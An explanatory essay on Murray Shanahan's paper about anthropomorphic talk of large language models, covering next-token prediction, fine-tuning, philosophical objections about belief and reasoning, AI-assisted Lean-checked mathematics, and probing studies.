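# Murray Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" and its caution against anthropomorphism

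## The paper and its advice

*Talking About Large Language Models*, by Murray Shanahan (2022), is a paper about the words people use to describe these AI systems. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of human writing to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models, and the people who use and build them readily say that they "know", "believe" or "think" things. Shanahan advises people to step back repeatedly from such talk and recall how the systems work.

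Shanahan's reason for caution is practical. As these systems get better at imitating human language, people are more tempted to anthropomorphize them. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, and in this debate usually characteristics it lacks. Words such as "believes" add to the temptation. People who anthropomorphize a system may credit it with abilities it doesn't have, and then decide badly about whether to trust or release it.

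Imperial College London lists Shanahan as Professor of Cognitive Robotics and as a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind, which he joined in 2017. His earlier book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) deals with cognition, consciousness and the body. His approach to language owes much to the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that language makes sense only as part of the activities people share.

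Shanahan writes as someone impressed by the technology. In *Large Language Models*, a web page about his research, he recalls that OpenAI's GPT-3 caught his attention in 2020 because it could pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input and continue it. He would not have expected that ability to come from training on next-word prediction, even with a very large body of text.

### From preprint to journal

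Shanahan posted the first version on arXiv in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, and revised it in January and February 2023. The January version covers fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model (for instance, towards answers that human raters prefer), in one footnote, and the February version adds a section on it. *Communications of the ACM* accepted the paper that September and published Shanahan's *Talking about large language models* (2024) online on 25 January 2024 and in its February issue.

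The journal version keeps most of the January preprint's argument, often word for word. In a new sentence, Shanahan clarifies that he is asking people to avoid misleading uses of everyday psychological words, not recommending "wholesale avoidance" of them. In the preprint's abstract, he worries that people will see the systems as more human-like than they are. In the journal, he adds that comparison with humans misleads in both directions. A user may expect human-level performance on a task where the system falls short of it, or merely human-level performance where the system could do better. This makes the case for caution much stronger, since it no longer depends on thinking that the systems are weak. Shanahan is also a little more generous in the journal about systems that can look things up, granting that "belief" becomes somewhat less misleading for them.

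Some smaller changes go in the opposite direction. In January Shanahan wrote that a bare-bones model (his term for the trained network alone) doesn't "really" know anything, with quotation marks around "really". The journal version omits the marks, which may be only a matter of house style, but they qualified the claim. In a 2024 clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he picks out that sentence as one that could make him look like a reductionist, someone who holds that a language model is nothing more than a next-token predictor and so cannot have mental states. The line under the headline on the paper's web page at the journal has lost a qualifier too. It describes applying the intuitions people use on one another to AI systems as "a serious mistake", while in the paper the mistake is to apply them "unreflectingly".

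### The model and what people build around it

People use "large language model" both for the trained network and for any product built on one. Shanahan thinks clarity depends on distinguishing the two. Shanahan (2023) gives GPT-4 as an example of a bare-bones model and ChatGPT as an example of a system built on one, in a plain-language summary of *Talking About Large Language Models* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

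The bare-bones model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, where a token is a word, part of a word or a character. Its output is a probability for every token that might come next:

P(next token | text so far)

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the probability of the next token as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the string of tokens so far, wₙ₊₁ is the next token, and the vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to minimize its prediction errors across the training text.

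Suppose the text so far is "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and each word is one token. The model might return probabilities of 0.80 for "Neil", 0.05 for "Buzz" and 0.04 for "the", with the remaining 0.11 spread over all the other tokens. (These figures are invented.) Separate software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it draws "Neil", it adds "Neil" to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Now "Armstrong" might get 0.95, so the chance of getting "Neil Armstrong" is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. About one time in twenty, the first draw will be "Buzz" and "Aldrin" will very probably follow, which makes the sentence false even though it is fluent.

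Strictly speaking, a bare-bones model only returns a table of probabilities; it doesn't answer anybody. In the original paper, Shanahan speaks loosely of giving the model a prompt and of the model responding. In the 2024 note, he says more strictly that the bare-bones model "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". The stricter wording is better because it attributes even the production of a sentence to the larger system.

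The simplest such system needs two loops. The inner loop is the one in the Moon example, which samples a token, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. The outer loop waits for the user to type something, adds it to the transcript, runs the inner loop, shows the user the reply and waits again. The model's input at each step is the transcript so far, which grows as the conversation goes on.

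Two loops alone would not make a good conversationalist. Shanahan's example is a user who asks which country is south of Rwanda. In ordinary text, a question followed directly by its answer, with nothing to mark a change of speaker, may not be a very likely sequence. But plays and film scripts are full of questions and answers, each labelled with the speaker's name. So the developer puts a hidden passage in script format, called the dialogue prompt, before whatever the user types. Shanahan's sample prompt introduces a conversation between a human user and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". In two sample exchanges, the user asks what 2+2 is and where Albert Einstein was born, and BOT answers correctly. The real user's question about Rwanda comes next, and the text ends with BOT's name and a colon. The most likely continuation of such a script is a correct answer, "Burundi is south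 of Rwanda". The software removes the speaker labels, and the user sees what looks like a reply.

A system with only these parts, and so without tools, vision or a body, is a simple dialogue agent. Commercial chatbots add fine-tuning and often much more. Shanahan argues that they all have the same function at their centre, next-token prediction, as do translators and programs that summarise the news. He finds its versatility remarkable, and one surprise he describes at the start of the paper is how many tasks that demand intelligence in humans can be handled this way.

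### Neil Armstrong, a little star and the Shire

Shanahan uses three completions to show what it means to keep in mind how a model works. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Given "Twinkle twinkle", it will continue with "little star", and given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it will continue with "the Shire", the hobbits' homeland in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels.

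Shanahan says that a person who types the first prompt, seemingly to ask who first walked on the Moon, is in an important sense asking a different question: which words are most likely to follow the prompt, given the statistical distribution of words in the vast public body of English text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. Shanahan then restates the other two prompts in almost exactly the same form to show that the question stays the same when the words of the prompt change.

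The three cases differ a great deal to a human reader. Armstrong was a real man, the Moon is a real object, and the first completion is true because of something that happened there. Frodo's return is a fact about an imaginary world, so a reader would check it in a novel. The little star is "barely even a fictional object", as Shanahan puts it, and the completion is right only if those words occur in the rhyme. The function's output doesn't show these differences. If "Neil" gets a probability of 0.80 in one case and "little" gets 0.80 in another, the two numbers are of the same kind, with no label for fact, fiction or verse. The difference matters when someone wants to use the answer, since, as Shanahan remarks, there is no point in looking for Frodo's descendants in the English county of Surrey.

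Shanahan's examples correctly describe what goes into a bare-bones model and what comes out. They don't rule out the ordinary description, and he doesn't say they do. He allows that "on one level" the person who types the nursery rhyme is asking for the lyrics, and that a developer who types the line about Frodo may be testing the model's knowledge of Tolkien. The examples also leave open what happens between input and output. A network could return the same kind of number in all three cases and still process a sentence about the Moon differently from one about the Shire.

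### Why the usual shorthand stops being harmless

Folk psychology is the everyday vocabulary of belief, knowledge, desire and intention that people use to explain one another's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes it as a way of making sense of intentional actions, and notes that moral, legal and educational practices rely on it. People also apply it to machines. Shanahan's examples are a watch that doesn't realise the clocks have changed, a phone that thinks it is in the car park and a mail server that won't talk to the network.

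Shanahan calls this habit the intentional stance, a term he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening the case. When even the design is too hard to follow, one can take the intentional stance. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In Dennett's example, a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would lose a rook later and doesn't want that.

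Shanahan regards anthropomorphic talk about familiar technology as useful shorthand for processes whose details people don't know or don't care about. It does no harm because nobody acts on it. People don't scold a watch for its mistake or urge a mail server to try harder.

Language models remove that safeguard. In 2022 researchers found that a model does better on reasoning problems if the user tells it to "think step by step", as one might tell a person. Shanahan calls the temptation to see human characteristics in such a system "almost overwhelming". He argues that once people may be taking the shorthand literally, researchers can no longer assume that everyone will discount it, whether in scientific papers or in conversations with policymakers and journalists. Shanahan has not measured how often readers are misled. He relies on how convincing the systems are and on earlier writing about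 the risks of conversational AI.

Giving up the shorthand also makes descriptions more cumbersome. Shanahan admits that it is easier to say that ChatGPT thinks you wrote a certain paper than to say that its parameters predispose it to emit one string when prompted with another. In the summary for the Montreal institute, he concedes that the only alternatives he had offered were low-level and mechanistic, and points readers to his later proposal to describe chatbots as playing roles.

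Dennett considered the intentional stance more than shorthand. His thesis in *True Believers* is that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On that view, a chatbot that people can predict well enough by attributing beliefs to it would have beliefs, and there would be no stricter sense in which it lacked them. Shanahan uses the concept without adopting the thesis. In a footnote remark added for the journal version, he says he is not committed to Dennett's whole project. A summary box on that version's first page states that bare-bones models are not "true believers", apparently a nod to Dennett's title.

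### What Shanahan does not claim

Shanahan explicitly leaves open the possibility that a system based on a language model could, in principle, be properly described in terms of beliefs, intentions or reason. He offers no theory of belief or intention and takes no position on whether the words a model produces have meaning. In the Montreal summary, he adds that his main target is the disembodied language model, not artificial intelligence in general.

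He also explains what he means by "really", which the paper uses often. For him, asking whether X "really" has Y means asking whether people would still want to use the word Y after learning more about the nature of X, not asking about some metaphysical fact. The 2024 note applies this to the whole paper. When he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, readers should take him to mean that "belief" is not always the appropriate word for what lies behind a model's output, even if it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. This attitude goes back at least to the 2010 book, where he wanted to banish "philosophically insidious uses" of the verb "to be".

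The paper is about the use of words, as Shanahan says, but it must also be about machines, because advice to avoid a word needs a reason and his reasons are claims about machines. He says, for example, that the bare-bones model only predicts sequences, and that it has no means of checking its predictions against the world. Those claims can be true or false whatever anyone thinks about metaphysics. His test for "really" also makes the advice depend on what people find out about the systems, and at the time of writing he thought a theoretical understanding of their inner workings was "still pending".

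## What follows from predicting the next token

The phrase "next-token predictor" describes the form of a model's input and output, and that form rules out very little. A chess move, a medical diagnosis and the last line of a proof can each be the next thing in a text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently. The proof covers what such predictors could do, not what training will produce, so it doesn't show that any existing model can reason. But the fact that a model predicts tokens isn't enough to establish that it can't.

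### Reasoning as pattern completion

Shanahan thinks the answer to whether these systems really have beliefs is usually "no", but he finds the question of whether they reason "harder to settle", because formal logic doesn't depend on content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and one can draw that conclusion without knowing what a squirgle is. His main objection to saying that a chatbot has beliefs is that it lacks contact with the world, and this objection therefore doesn't apply to saying that it reasons.

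Shanahan says that someone who types "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is asking which words are likely to come next, given the public body of text, rather than instructing the model to carry out a deduction. "Socrates is mortal" is a good answer to that question. He gives the same account of a prompt about Neil Armstrong, but it works less well for Socrates. The premises in the prompt are enough to settle whether the conclusion about Socrates follows, whereas whether Armstrong walked on the Moon depends on something outside the text. A system that reliably supplies the right conclusion for any premises of that shape, including premises about made-up things like squirgles, is at least computing the right function, though this leaves open how it does so.

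Harder problems take several steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user puts a few worked examples before the real question, with every intermediate step spelled out. The model then tends to write out steps of its own, and it gets more answers right. It is tempting to say that the examples teach the model to reason, but Shanahan thinks "pattern completion" is more accurate. He illustrates it with nonsense words:

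brink, brank -> brunk
spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy
crick, crack ->

The most likely continuation is "cruck". Each complete line has the form XiY, XaY -> XuY, where X and Y stand for the letters around the vowel ("cr" and "ck" in the last line). The model can produce "cruck" even if this example wasn't in its training data, because human writing is full of lists whose entries share a form. Like the line about "brink", a worked logic problem sets a pattern that the model's own steps continue.

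Shanahan describes the models as predicting the next token, but he doesn't mean to belittle them. He says that a program that only cut and pasted fragments of its training text could not solve new problems, and that a large enough model may plausibly acquire a somewhat general mechanism for completing patterns. He also warns against picturing the model as an average person, because it models what an enormous population has written collectively. A correct answer can therefore be the most likely continuation even if few individuals would have given it.

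Shanahan worries that completing a pattern does not necessarily preserve truth, since a text can have the shape of a proof and contain a bad step. He contrasts language models with theorem provers, programs that apply rules of inference. People can trust a theorem prover because the causal steps of its computation mirror the logical steps of the argument, which Shanahan calls being faithful to logic. He allows that larger models might one day perform as well, but asks whether anyone could trust them.

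He sees two routes to that trust. One is to embed the model in an algorithm that is faithful to logic. In work led by Toni Creswell, which Shanahan describes on his web page, he and his colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting often performed poorly. They devised a method called selection-inference, which breaks a problem into steps and has language models solve each independently. The other route is to reverse-engineer the bare model and find a mechanism inside it that is faithful to logic.

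### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that raters favour. Shanahan thinks this doesn't complicate his description much. He says the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, although a "slightly skewed" one.

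Shanahan's example is Boris Frump, an invented politician whom half the population reveres and the other half reviles. Given "Boris Frump is a", the raw model might be equally likely to produce a compliment or a crude anatomical insult. If the raters' instructions favour neutrality, the tuned model will produce something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan says the user is now asking a slightly different question: among the continuations that would best please users and raters, which is the likeliest?

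A standard formula, which is not Shanahan's, shows how large the change can be. Suppose that training rewards the model for answers that raters like and penalizes it for drifting away from the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, then

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying, one divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. A large β keeps the model close to the base, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Here is the Frump example with invented numbers and β = 0.5:

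| Continuation | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 0.45 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.061 | 0.01 |
| Insult | 0.45 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.061 | 0.01 |
| Bland description | 0.10 | 2 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 0.98 |

An answer that the base model gave one time in ten is now almost certain. "Slightly skewed" is a poor description of that change in Frump, Shanahan's own example. It may be a fair description elsewhere. For example, if raters have no preference among the likely continuations of a prompt, the rewards are equal and the probabilities don't change.

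Shanahan also suggests picturing a tuned model as a raw model trained on the original data plus many texts by users and raters. He says there would have to be enough of these extra texts to dominate the less favoured ones. To raise the probability of the bland answer from 0.10 to 0.98 this way, developers would need to add about 4,000 bland descriptions of Frump for every 100 descriptions already in the data, which would skew the public body of text far more than slightly.

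He then runs the thought experiment in the opposite direction. With a vast number of raters and a vast amount of time, one could start with a model that emits random tokens and reward it, first for fragments such as "he said" and eventually for whole sentences, until it matched a conventionally trained model. Shanahan concludes that the final product matters more than the process that made it. This seems right, but it weakens any argument that starts from the training objective. If raters' approval alone could in principle have produced the same network, then we can infer little about what the network can do from the fact that developers trained it to predict text.

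### Training on answers a program can check

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 fit Shanahan's description even less well. Their developers train them on problems with checkable answers, such as calculations or programming tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the developers reinforce the ones that pass. This process doesn't require people to rate the wording or write the solutions.

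If a base model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula with β = 0.1 gives a success rate of about 96%. These numbers are also invented, and real training may not reach the ideal balance. One could adapt Shanahan's question again and ask which words that a checker would accept are most likely to follow, but a success rate of 96% would be due far more to the checker than to how often people write such solutions.

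The network still predicts tokens, but calling its probabilities a model of human language is much less informative, since they also reflect which outputs pass the test. Shanahan says that a model that appears to reason does so by "mimicking well-formed arguments" in its training data or prompt. That description fits poorly when the model learned from arguments it produced in its own successful attempts.

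*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception with a kernel of truth. The phrase describes the mechanism correctly, but it is incomplete because later training alters the distribution over next tokens, and because a model in a loop with tools can use its predictions to choose actions and receive the results as new input. The second point is close to Shanahan's distinction between a model and the system around it.

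### The word "just"

Some philosophers think this description of models is incomplete. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote Shanahan as an explicit proponent of the view they criticize. They imagine two systems that predict tokens, one that answers questions about baseball and one that gives baking advice. Saying that the first system predicts the next token doesn't explain why it can list who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg, because the same is true of the second system.

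Shanahan can partly reply that his description always includes the text whose distribution the model has learned, and these two systems learned from different text. But this explains only which subject each system is good at, not how either keeps a whole paragraph coherent. To explain coherence, Grzankowski and colleagues point to the associations a network has learned among many tokens at once. They conclude that a model maps token networks as well as predicting the next token.

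They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it better for play. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but on their account it is still just a water displacer, because its maker designed it for that and has changed the basic product little. Fine-tuning makes a language model more like Play-Doh, because developers have reshaped it to answer questions and give advice.

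This is a good objection to Shanahan's "not so much", but less of one to his main description, because the two sides mean different things by "function". Shanahan means the mathematical operation that turns text into probabilities, while his critics mean the job people have shaped the system to do. A chatbot can be both an answerer of questions and a next-token predictor, just as Play-Doh is both a toy and a particular compound.

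The last comparison Grzankowski and colleagues make is with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. The biologist and philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, such as genes, from interactors, such as organisms, which engage with the world and so affect which replicators spread. An account of the replicators alone leaves out much of what happens. Similarly, they argue, an account of how a model assembles text token by token leaves out the organization of its sentences and paragraphs. This is a convincing case for studying the higher levels, but it doesn't refute Shanahan, who asks people to remember the token-level account and doesn't say it is the only one worth having.

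In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the general mistake the "just an X" fallacy. A sceptic shows that a system is an X and concludes that it is just an X. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Their examples come from writers such as Cal Newport and Gary Marcus, not from Shanahan. A more careful sceptic might add that token prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who leaves understanding and answering out of what needs explaining has assumed the conclusion. The second point is too quick, because a sceptic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as strings following other strings, and then ask what explains it best.

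Shanahan is most open to this charge when he argues that a bare-bones model has no real knowledge because sequence prediction is "all it does, at a fundamental level". Here "all it does" means "just". But he adds a premise, that the model lacks the means to use the concepts of truth and falsehood as people do. That premise may be wrong, but with it the argument does more than move from "is" to "is just". He never concludes that the model doesn't reason.

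A low-level explanation undermines a mental one only if the two compete. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) ask whether accepting the low-level explanation requires rejecting the mental one and, if so, whether the low-level one is better. Human behaviour has explanations in terms of nerve cells, and few people infer from this that nobody has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues also use the Socrates example, but draw the opposite conclusion from it. Predicting the word that completes the syllogism can itself be a logical task, so training on prediction is no evidence that a model hasn't learned logic. They allow that explanations sometimes compete. If a model describes conscious experience, its training on people's descriptions may explain this completely, with no need to suppose that it has experiences.

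They add that "it predicts tokens" can explain any output after the fact but can't be used to forecast what a model will output. The description fits both a model that matches superficial patterns and one with a general ability, even though the two will perform differently when someone changes the puzzle.

In his remark about Socrates, Shanahan seems to think the explanations compete, since he says the user is not requesting a deduction but "rather" asking about likely words. But his account of trust implies that they don't. If researchers could look inside a next-token predictor and find a mechanism that reasons faithfully, then predicting tokens can't rule out reasoning. The account of trust is more carefully worked out, so it should take precedence over the remark about Socrates.

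Another possible view is that models think but don't reason. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply to an argument from rationality that language models do not think. They suggest that if the models do think, they probably do so purely by association. Shanahan's pattern completion is similar, though he doesn't call it thought.

### What Shanahan says he meant

In his note of November 2024, Shanahan says that he intended no reductionism, and he cites Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's paper in connection with the reductionist reading. He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence in humans can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. He now wishes he had written "cast as" and had not seemed to rule out calling the models intelligent. He had already said that "really" carries no metaphysical weight, and he now says the same of "just".

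The new wording, "cast", is better than "reduce", which suggests that reasoning was never anything more than prediction. Casting a reasoning problem as prediction puts it into a form that a model can take as input, much as a pupil turns a word problem into an equation, without changing the problem.

Most of the original text supports Shanahan's reading of it. By February 2023, well before this criticism, the paper already had a footnote in which he explains "really" as a question about whether people would still want to use a word. His critics quote the word "just", but he attributes it to an imagined objector who says that models must surely be doing more than "just" predicting tokens. Shanahan replies that prediction is what they do, as a matter of engineering, and that what is noteworthy is how much they can do this way. A few lines later he credits them with "a different sort of intelligence"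 from that of any individual human, a description that a reductionist would be unlikely to use.

Shanahan's talk of a category mistake is more awkward. The term, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made familiar, means treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. Shanahan calls it a "profound category mistake" to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. These are different things to know, and since the point is about how the word "know" works, it fits his later account of the paper. But it doesn't show that a network with the first kind of knowledge lacks the second. He also says that the model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. That settles the question in advance, although in his footnote he makes the choice of words depend on what people discover. His critics had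 some reason to read him as a reductionist about the bare-bones model, but much less reason to read him that way about reasoning.

### Checked proofs and the process behind them

Shanahan was describing models that could solve unfamiliar reasoning problems "even if unreliably". The best systems can now do far more in mathematics. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the change from July 2025, when an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are deeply worried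 by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible, but they agree that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Liu, there were 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers had any.

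Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the system's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. A person who wants to rely on one particular argument can therefore have it checked, a possibility Shanahan left out when he wrote that the only way to fully trust the arguments of a pure language model would be to find a faithful mechanism inside it. The kernel is faithful to logic in Shanahan's sense, so the process that wrote the proof need not be. His "only way" still holds for unchecked arguments, because one sound proof doesn't guarantee that the same model's next one will be sound.

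Lean checks only what the code states. Xena gives the example of a short Lean statement that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version allows zero, so it is false: 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. A reader therefore has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper aims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

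The process behind the proofs still makes mistakes. Liu reports that OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another validates them, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Rethlas, which runs a generator and a verifier in a loop, used GPT-5.5 to produce a correct proof in 44 minutes for a problem on which GPT-5.5 Pro alone had given an incorrect proof. These systems resemble Shanahan's first route to trust, since they embed a model in a larger algorithm. But they work in ordinary language, and they don't guarantee that every step preserves truth.

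Liu calls what these agents do "reasoning in natural language", without scare quotes or qualification. Shanahan's own test is whether people still want to use the word "reasoning" once they know more about the systems. The mathematicians who build and use these systems already know that they predict tokens, and they still use the word. A fuller account of the mechanisms inside the systems might change that.

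## When a system can be said to believe something

Shanahan asks whether "know" means the same thing when applied to a person and to a dialogue agent. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says, "I think it's Burundi." Because Bob often gets such things wrong, she also asks BOT, a hypothetical simple dialogue agent, and gets the same answer. Alice might then reasonably remark that Bob and BOT both knew.

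Bob understands that Alice asked the question and that his answer will affect what she believes. He has some idea of what she knows and what she wants to find out. He answers to tell her a particular fact, a purpose Shanahan calls communicative intent. If she doubted him, he could look at a map, ask someone who knows the region or debate it with her. These methods work because people share a world and agree on standards for judging claims about it.

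Shanahan says that BOT has no communicative intent. He also denies that it knows a person is asking, "even under the licence of the intentional stance", Dennett's way of predicting behaviour. This denial goes too far, because BOT's hidden prompt describes the user as a human, and a chatbot that adapts its answers to what users have revealed about themselves is easier to predict if we say it knows those things. In the 2024 note, Shanahan himself finds it natural to say that ChatGPT knows someone is a computer scientist. His argument requires only the weaker claim that this is a loose way of talking.

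Shanahan returns to the nursery rhyme to show that knowing a likely word differs from knowing a fact. A person can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't state anything. The two kinds of knowledge can still go together. A geography teacher, for example, knows that "Burundi" completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" because she knows where Burundi is.

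### The argument in premises

Shanahan's case against saying that BOT believes what it says can be set out like this:

1. Belief in the full sense requires a capacity to tell truth from falsehood, which includes updating on evidence from the world.
2. The mechanisms inside a bare-bones model can't, on their own, respond to whether the text it predicts is true.
3. Putting the model in a conversation loop adds no such capacity.

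So neither the bare-bones model nor the simple dialogue agent has beliefs in the full sense.

Shanahan says in a note that the concept of belief is tied to behaviour, so it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of a completely passive function. A dialogue agent does behave, so the idea that it has beliefs at least makes sense, though he thinks that something as simple as BOT has none.

Shanahan considers the objection that a network, in learning to predict text, might have developed mechanisms that deserve names such as "knowledge" and "belief". He grants that training could find such mechanisms if they improved prediction, but replies that a bare-bones model doesn't make judgements. He accepts that the model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, though the model also contains everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. But he thinks that saying the model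 "knows" something is a figure of speech, like saying that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is.

The encyclopedia example shows that storing a fact isn't the same as believing it, but it is less helpful for understanding what happens when someone asks a model a question. An encyclopedia contains only the sentences its editors wrote, whereas a model can answer a question nobody has asked before, so something in the network must work out the answer.

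### Does belief need a way of checking?

Cappelen and Dever reply to Shanahan by first arguing that having the concept of truth requires very little. On deflationary theories, calling "snow is white" true says no more than that snow is white, and ChatGPT can use the word that way. They also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. Most people who write the training text are trying to say true things, and training keeps the network settings that fit this text and weakens the others, much as natural selection gave hearts the job of circulating blood. The analogy is weaker than they suggest, because training on prediction rewards matching the text whether or not it is true, so it reinforces widespread mistakes as much as widespread truths.

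Cappelen and Dever also argue that text is a form of contact with the world. They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, yet they can talk about the mountains because other people's words connect them to the place. On this view, which philosophers call externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on its causal history, and a speaker need not be able to pick the thing out. This may well explain how BOT's "Burundi" refers to Burundi. But Shanahan takes no position on meaning, and he asks what BOT could do if the text were wrong. Cappelen and Dever concede that training on a sentence isn't the same as being told it, since the model doesn't yet understand English at that point.

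Cappelen and Dever give an example of ChatGPT updating its confidence. A user tells it that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that he has picked one at random. ChatGPT is 99.9% confident that the marble is red. When the user adds that the marble is small, that confidence falls to 0%. They add that many people are dogmatic and update badly, yet nobody concludes that these people have no beliefs.

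The remark about dogmatic people misses Shanahan's point, because he asks that a believer be able to check its beliefs against the world, not that it do so well. A dogmatic person can still go to the kitchen and find that the kettle is off. The marble example is a better reply, since it shows a chatbot revising an answer because of what someone tells it. But the user could be lying, and a chatbot without tools cannot check by looking at the marble.

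Cappelen and Dever expect this answer and reply that a system that has only testimony can check one report against another. They say that a demand to go beyond all evidence and compare it with the world is either trivial or impossible. Someone who wonders whether a bird is the colour it appears to be can make the trivial check by looking at the bird, but it's impossible to obtain evidence that isn't just more evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but Shanahan asks only for the trivial kind of check, which BOT can't make because it can't look at the bird.

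Other accounts of belief have weaker requirements. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationists such as Dennett, who hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains its complex behaviour, and representationalists such as Jerry Fodor, who require an internal state that represents a fact and has the right effects on the rest of the system. Neither account explicitly requires that the believer be able to check its beliefs against the world. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who can act only through text, and they see no reason why such a person couldn't have beliefs.

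However, they don't conclude that chatbots have beliefs. They think the most serious difficulty is that a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute stable beliefs and goals to the model. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that is close to Shanahan's first premise. Helton argues that people ought to give up a belief when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't, so a believer must be able to change their mind. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, which raises doubt about whether it can do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from examples and corrections within a conversation, because its internal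 activity changes. They allow that, on Helton's view, it might have only momentary beliefs and no standing ones. For example, if Alice corrected BOT's geography today, the next user would still get the old answer.

Shanahan says he offers no theory of belief, so he can't claim that these other accounts are mistaken. His premise is more convincing as a description of what people usually expect of someone who is said to believe something. If they hear that someone believes there is milk in the fridge, they expect that person to stop saying so after opening the door and finding none.

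### Looking for truth inside the network

Shanahan might use "sensitive to the truth" to mean that something inside the model differs systematically between true and false sentences, which researchers can test. Or he might mean that something inside the model can compare a sentence with the thing it describes. A network whose only input is text can't do this, but neither could a human brain cut off from its senses. On this reading, the second premise only restates the claim that belief needs contact with the world.

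The usual test is a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's internal activity and tries to predict some feature of the input. In a 2024 preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein describe an early example, Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the internal activity that seemed to represent a square, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. This showed that the network was using the information, and that the probe hadn't merely computed the position itself.

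Othello-GPT shows that a sequence predictor can keep track of something its input never directly describes. It is weaker evidence about truth, because the moves determine the position on the board, while nothing in the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" determines which country that is.

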